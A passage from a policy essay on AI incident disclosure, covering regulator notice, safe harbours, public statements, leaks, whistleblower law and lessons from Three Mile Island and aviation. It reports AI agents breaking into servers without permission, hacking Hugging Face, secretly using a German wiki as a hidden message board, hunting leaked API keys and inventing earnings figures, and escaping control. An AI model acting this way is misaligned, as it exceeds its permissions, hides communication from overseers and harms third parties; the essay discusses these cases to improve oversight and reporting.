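Liability is a harder problem, because a written admission may help a victim sue, and prosecutors could argue that the developer recklessly allowed an agent to break the law. But silence also carries legal risk, especially if the developer has assured customers that its systems are secure. The developer can limit its risk by keeping the notice factual. The notice can say that the agent logged in at 18:42, which the server's logs will show anyway, and omit legal conclusions such as "our monitoring was negligent", which nobody needs on the first night.

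Each notice also adds people who can leak. A developer might have to inform three states, the AI Office, CISA and the task force. If ten people read the report at each, that adds 60 people to the 20 insiders in the earlier model, and at the same assumed rates the chance of a leak before a solution rises from 17% to 44%. Officials may leak less often than the model assumes, but they do little to speed up the solution unless some of them can help with it. The developer should therefore give regulators the facts that would do least harm if published. It should share the working attack only with the agency staff who will use it, after asking how they store it.

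The more incidents companies report, the greater the risk that the agency receiving the reports will be overloaded. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the AI companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A thousand reports in three months would be about 11 a day. If an analyst spent two hours on each, three analysts could keep up. If companies also reported near-misses one by one, and there were ten times as many, the agency would need about 27 more analysts. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a small office could handle real incidents and that companies should report near-misses in batches. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near-misses, so that serious reports don't get lost among them.

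Unread reports would be worse than none if they led people to believe that someone was monitoring incidents. State offices may lack the staff to analyse the reports they receive, and Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict passing on material about companies' internal use of their models. Where the law allows, the developer should also send a copy of its report directly to the national agency.

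### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not be used against the reporter in specified ways. It may bar a regulator from fining a company based on the company's own report, or prevent the report from being used in a lawsuit. A safe harbour differs from confidentiality. California's exemption from public-records requests, for example, keeps journalists from obtaining a report but doesn't by itself stop the state from acting on it.

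In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack under its rules, and limits how regulators may use that information. The law may not cover a transcript of a model's reasoning, which is often what responders most need to share. Constantin reported in November that it was due to expire in December 2026.

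The evidence that such promises produce more candid reports comes mostly from other fields. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report mistakes but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the aviation safety network GAIN. Because the law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, the increase can't be credited to the protection alone, and a larger number of reports doesn't prove that each was more candid. The result also may not carry over to AI companies, because controllers feared for their own jobs, while companies fear lawsuits, rivals and lost customers.

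There is little evidence that legal protection leads AI developers to report more incidents. The Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties or liability. This is plausible, but the Forum offers no data, and its members would benefit from the protection. A government could test the claim by granting a safe harbour for two years and having an auditor compare the reports with the companies' internal logs. If companies didn't report a larger proportion of their incidents, the protection would not be worth keeping.

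The main danger is that a company could report an incident in order to hide the facts. The protection should therefore cover only the report, not the underlying facts. A victim could not quote the report in court but could still obtain the server logs and question the engineers. The company should lose the protection if it knowingly leaves out information a victim could act on, or if it reports the incident after a journalist has contacted it about it.

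Who receives the report may matter as much as the legal wording. In US aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, so that pilots don't have to confess to the regulator that can suspend their licences. AI incident reporting could work the same way. A technical body such as NIST could receive the candid account and pass on urgent warnings, while regulators such as the FTC would have to build any case from their own evidence.

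## Tell the public and open the record

A customer whose records an agent opened, or a website owner who has found strange entries in a server log, will usually learn about an incident from a public statement. A candid report to NIST may help its analysts, but it won't reach these people.

### When to speak and when to wait

A public statement helps most when its readers can act on it. For example, if an agent has taken customers' passwords, a public statement may be the company's fastest way to tell all of them to change their passwords.

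Readers may also have evidence that the developer lacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their account on 4 September 2026. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. An earlier announcement would have prompted the owners of other neglected websites to check for similar posts.

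Developers should also speak once rumours are spreading, because silence can no longer keep the incident secret. It leaves people with a less accurate version of what happened, as happened with the rumours about the lattice results in November.

A statement should wait, or leave something out, if it would direct attackers to an unfixed flaw. Under OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, staff who find flaws in other people's software prefer to write to the maker privately and by default avoid public bug trackers. Details that would let someone copy an attack should stay out of every statement until most users have the fix. These are usually reasons to shorten a statement, not to withhold it. The main reason to keep even the existence of an incident secret is that the AI system is still at large and may be reading the news.

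### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is a good test of these rules because officials had to speak for days about a machine they did not understand. At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors shut down after a pump failed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

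That morning the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that it had recorded no significant radiation and expected none outside the plant. Just before 11 a.m. the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, said everything was under control. By late afternoon he told reporters that the company had given both him and them conflicting information.

On Friday a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Officials at Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) headquarters, near Washington, had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh questioned the advice. He first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. That morning, a Metropolitan Edison vice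 president told reporters he didn't know why the company needed to tell them "each and every thing that we do".

President Jimmy Carter sent a senior NRC official, Harold Denton, to the plant that day. The White House and the governor's office agreed that only Denton would describe the state of the reactor. The governor would speak about evacuation, and the White House about federal help. On Saturday the company's vice president said he thought the crisis was over, and Denton contradicted him within hours. The company then stopped holding briefings.

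Having one spokesman reduced the confusion but didn't settle the experts' disagreements. On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported, from a source at NRC headquarters, that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. Denton and Thornburgh held a late press conference to say there was no immediate danger. By Sunday the NRC's experts had found that the alarming calculation was wrong, because the reactor could not have held enough free oxygen for an explosion.

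Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported in October 1979. The commission found no systematic cover-up. Officials had been confused about the facts and had disagreed with one another, and neither the company nor the NRC had a plan for informing the public. News coverage contained more reassuring statements than alarming ones. The radiation doses were so low that the main effect on health was mental stress. The commission also found that the NRC had made no effort to tell the public that the hydrogen scare was a mistake, which is partly why people went on believing it.

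Denton had done better than the company, but the Commission recommended that the plant's operator be the main source of information on the state of the plant in future accidents, because the operator manages the accident. The NRC would support it with technical briefings, and a state agency would report on radiation outside the plant. Under a similar division for an AI incident, the developer would describe its own system, and an agency or cloud provider would announce how many outside machines the agent had reached. Denton was credible because he was at the plant with his own technical staff, so a government spokesman who only repeats the developer's figures would add little.

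### Do warned people panic?

Fear of panic is a common reason for silence, but sociologists since the 1950s have found little evidence that people panic in disasters. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), Lee Clarke reviewed decades of research on fires, earthquakes and other disasters and concluded that people rarely panic. They usually look for their families and often help strangers. More often than panicking, people who receive a warning lose time checking whether it is true.

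Three Mile Island partly fits this pattern. Thornburgh advised a few thousand people to leave, but about 144,000 people within 15 miles left, mostly in an orderly way. In a survey for the NRC, most households that left cited confusing information as one reason. Such an evacuation can cause traffic accidents or leave hospitals short of staff even if nobody panics.

The research has other limits. Many of the studies define panic narrowly, as headlong or selfish flight, and most concern local dangers that people could see, such as fires and earthquakes. They are a weak guide to how people would respond to an invisible agent that may be on anyone's computer. Sensible individual decisions can also add up to a disaster. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss and a plan to raise money. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed the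 bank. If an AI incident affects banks or payment systems, officials should therefore have protective measures ready to announce along with the news.

### What to publish, and when

In July 2026 CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance for companies whose services fail. The main measures, listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026), are to write a communications plan that sets incident thresholds and audiences, use plain language, explain the root cause with technical information for users, and check each message against legal duties. One security executive told Security Magazine that the guidance contained nothing new at a high level and was most useful for its operational details and timing.

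The guidance suits an AI incident that causes an outage, which customers usually notice without an announcement. But the people affected by an agent may notice nothing for months, so a developer can't rely on complaints to learn that a threshold has been reached.

NIST, NSA and CISA address AI incidents directly, but put "Share Information Publicly" last among their ten practices. That order makes sense on the first night of an incident, but it could become a reason to delay telling the public if a developer waits for officials to finish their own review.

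The intervals below are a proposal. A developer should shorten them if the incident is growing.

| When | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Within an hour, if people need to protect themselves or the news is out | What happened, what to do, what remains unknown, and the time of the next update |
| Within 24 hours of discovery otherwise | The same, unless someone has written down a specific danger and the event that will end it |
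| Every day at a fixed time until containment, then every week | What has changed, even if the answer is nothing |
| Within an hour of confirming an error | A correction, in every place that carried the error |
| Within 30 days | A timeline of the established facts, without conclusions about the cause |
| Within 90 days | The developer's full report, with a list of what it leaves out |
| Within a year | The independent investigators' report |

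In the invented case, the first statement could go out the next morning, after the other company has secured its server:

> Last night, during a test, one of our AI agents logged in to another company's server without permission. It opened some customer records, and that company is contacting the people concerned. We stopped this copy of the agent at 19:31 UTC. We do not yet know whether other copies are running or why the agent did this. If you run a server and see logins from the addresses listed below, please save your logs and call us. We will publish an update at 18:00 UTC today, even if we have learned nothing new.

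The statement omits the phrase "we have no evidence of further access". Many readers would take that phrase to mean there was no further access, when the engineers may not have looked yet. Metropolitan Edison's early assurance about radiation caused the same kind of trouble.

The press office should write a correction template in advance. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials knew within minutes that it was false, but the correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, largely because the agency had not prepared for a false alert.

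### OpenAI's target times

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of odd or worrying behaviour. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then sort it into one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days when a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases with third parties, take longer, and the company may issue an early notice while they continue.

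By comparison, Anthropic published its report on the false police tip nine business days after finding the tip, which would meet the 12-day target. The Medicare breach became public six weeks after OpenAI's security team documented it. The new framework would probably put that breach on the slowest track because it involved a foreign government. The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have the weakest targets. OpenAI could fix this by promising an early notice within a few days in every such case, unless the notice would expose an unfixed flaw.

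The targets also can't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six behaviours in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin dated the earliest incident to October 2025. Both can be correct if OpenAI found that incident months after it happened.

OpenAI has gone further than the law requires in one respect. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the EU's code of practice go to authorities, not the public, and that the wiki posts don't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI's framework covers such cases. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of the newly reported incidents, in which a model searched public code for leaked API keys (credentials that let a program use an online service) and then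 invented earnings figures. People outside the company would probably not have discovered this.

### The first hour after a leak

Responders should expect a leak and decide beforehand who will do what. They should first establish which parts of the incident file have leaked, because a leak of the attack method needs a different response from a leak of the news that an incident happened.

| Minutes after the leak | Action |
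|---|---|
| 0–10 | Save a copy of what leaked, compare it with the file, and move the response to a clean channel if someone may have broken into the old one |
| 10–20 | Cancel any exposed passwords and keys |
| 20–40 | Call the victim, the software maker and the agency, starting with whoever the leak puts in most danger |
| 40–60 | Publish the prepared statement, corrected to fit what people now know |

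The second step can be hard, as CISA itself found. A contractor had published dozens of the agency's passwords and keys in a public code repository, where they stayed for almost six months. *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the agency quickly acknowledged a warning in May but needed more than 48 hours to cancel some of the most important keys. The agency blamed the complexity of its systems. A developer should practise replacing its keys before it has to do so in a hurry. A security researcher had sent the warning through a journalist, and the agency thanked them in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* for continuing to share information.

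Right after a leak, the organization should not deny a mostly true story because one detail is wrong, since that destroys trust when the rest comes out. The response team should not spend that time looking for the leaker, which someone else can do later from the access log. It should instead ask who can now join the response. If the leak has revealed the attack technique, there is little point in excluding a specialist to keep it secret.

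### Why staff leak, and what protects them

Some people leak for money or attention, but others have tried the official route first. Jiang Yanyong, for example, wrote to two Chinese-language broadcasters before his account of Beijing's SARS cases reached TIME. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays insiders for tips about fraud, and it has reported that roughly three-quarters or more of the employees it rewards had first raised the matter inside their company. That figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, so it may not hold for leakers in general.

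A developer can prevent some leaks by answering concerns quickly. Under OpenAI's framework, employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. An appeal helps when a middle manager is blocking disclosure, but not when the senior leaders want silence. During an incident, staff should also be able to reach an independent board member who must reply within a day. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so employees whose internal complaints fail need to know which outsiders they can tell with legal protection.

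California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law's AI safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

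These protections have large gaps. They don't cover an engineer outside the risk teams who sees the first alert, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is so high that a break-in like the one in the invented case might not qualify. A monthly update is also too slow for an incident that may be over in a week.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general labour law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a suspected breach of the law. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report suspected lawbreaking. Neither helps much if the AI's behaviour is dangerous but legal, as current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The EU's whistleblower directive goes further and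 can protect someone who goes public about a breach of the laws it covers, if the public interest is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. None of these laws would protect an American who gives classified information to a journalist.

### End the secrecy on purpose

Facts tend to stay secret after the reason for withholding them has passed because nobody has the job of releasing them. When the incident ends, the planning section should hand its list of withheld facts to a named person, who publishes each fact when its expiry event occurs or explains in writing why not. If that person does neither by the final date, the fact should become public automatically.

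The developer should produce two versions of its report, one full and one public. The public version leaves out working attacks, personal data and genuine trade secrets, and marks each gap with a reason and a review date. An independent reviewer reads both versions and states publicly whether the gaps change the conclusions. Without that statement, readers have to guess, and journalists will look for the gaps themselves. Fortune, for example, promised in the headline of *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) to tell readers what the company had left out.

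To prevent anyone from secretly rewriting the full version later, the developer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of it on the day of publication. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even a comma in the file would produce a different string. The hash of a long document reveals almost nothing about its contents. When the secrecy ends, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the released file is the original, although this can't show whether the original was honest.

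Investigators will also need evidence that the report doesn't contain. The developer should keep the transcripts, network logs, monitoring alerts, staff messages about the incident and an encrypted copy of the model. Hoefer notes that the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

Independent investigators should run the investigation and decide what it covers. METR and Redwood Research could not assess OpenAI's response because their agreement excluded it. The Kemeny Commission could compel witnesses to testify, and it examined both the regulator and the company in about six months. A government that wants a similar investigation for AI needs to give somebody those powers before the next serious incident, since Congress may not act as quickly as it did in 1979.

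### Two models from aviation

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and a separate agency, NASA, collects confidential reports. Pilots, controllers and others use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and close calls.

| | NTSB investigation | NASA's reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | Can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or ground aircraft | None, since NASA doesn't regulate airlines |
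| What the public gets | The evidence file and a report on the probable cause | Reports without names, in a searchable database |
| Why people cooperate | Companies that take part see evidence early | The aviation regulator waives the penalty for many unintentional violations reported within ten days |
| Limit on use against them | Nobody may use the Board's report in a civil suit for damages | The regulator may not use the report to enforce its rules |
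| What remains usable | The facts that investigators collected | Evidence from other sources, and reports of accidents or crimes |

The limit on using NTSB reports in lawsuits covers the Board's conclusions about the cause. A victim's lawyer can still use the investigators' factual findings and hire an expert to interpret them. NASA's reporting system relies mainly on anonymity. Staff remove the reporter's name, so someone suing an airline would struggle to link a report to a particular flight. The rule against using these reports binds the regulator but not private plaintiffs.

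*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine industries and calls NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. It finds that systems rarely succeed at both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering information. A country may therefore need a separate system for each.

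The NTSB also controls what participants say in public. In June 2024, it cut Boeing's access to its investigation of a panel that blew out of a 737 in flight, after the company discussed the unfinished investigation with reporters. An investigator of AI incidents could use the same sanction, but would have to exempt warnings that people need for their safety.

Neither model transfers easily to AI. The law requires aircraft to carry recorders, but AI investigators depend on whatever logs the developer kept. Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity, as with anonymous reports between developers. A NASA-style system would work better for individual employees because there are thousands of them, although an employer might still recognise an event that only three people saw.

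### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI proposed changes to state and EU reporting rules in September 2026. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the public learned of the year's incidents only from outside researchers, government testers, and announcements by developers and victims, and that the reporting laws already in force left important gaps.

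| Recommendation | How it bears on known cases |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | The same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months before Three Mile Island |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The main incidents of 2026 began there |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI chose which period METR could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
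| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators can't examine logs that nobody saved |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI had reason to fear admitting the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | The RBMK designer promised changes before Chernobyl and didn't make them |

The last recommendation may matter most. After the Ohio event, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The manufacturer had still not sent plants new instructions when the accident happened 13 months later. A law that required only a report would have changed nothing. Independent investigation is probably the most expensive of the seven recommendations, and legislators would have to define "serious" more simply than the state laws do.

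### When a candid report becomes evidence

The main objection to this openness is Hoefer's point that an honest report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps an engineer. Evidence from ordinary cyberattacks supports him. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, and found that lawyers who feared lawsuits often told investigators not to advise the client on improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. A duty to publish could make this worse, because a company can comply by publishing a report that contains very little.

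One reply is to copy the NTSB and keep the analysis out of lawsuits while leaving the facts open. An engineer could then write that better monitoring would have caught the agent on the first day, and nobody could quote that sentence in a suit for damages, though the victim would still have the logs. US federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. Plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent.

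Defenders of openness also answer that silence gives a company little legal protection. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the company to hand over its logs and emails, and a jury may judge a company that hid an incident more harshly than one that reported it. A good report can help an honest company by recording the precautions it took. Hoefer adds that courts could use such reports to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, and insurers could use them to see which controls reduce risk.

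These replies are stronger against civil suits than against prosecution. The NTSB rule does not stop a prosecutor, and extending it to do so could let a reckless company escape punishment by confessing first. Victims also have a fair complaint, since they may not be able to afford an expert to reconstruct what official investigators already know. A developer that wants protection for its analysis should therefore have to give victims the complete factual record of what its agent did to them, at its own expense, before any lawsuit begins.
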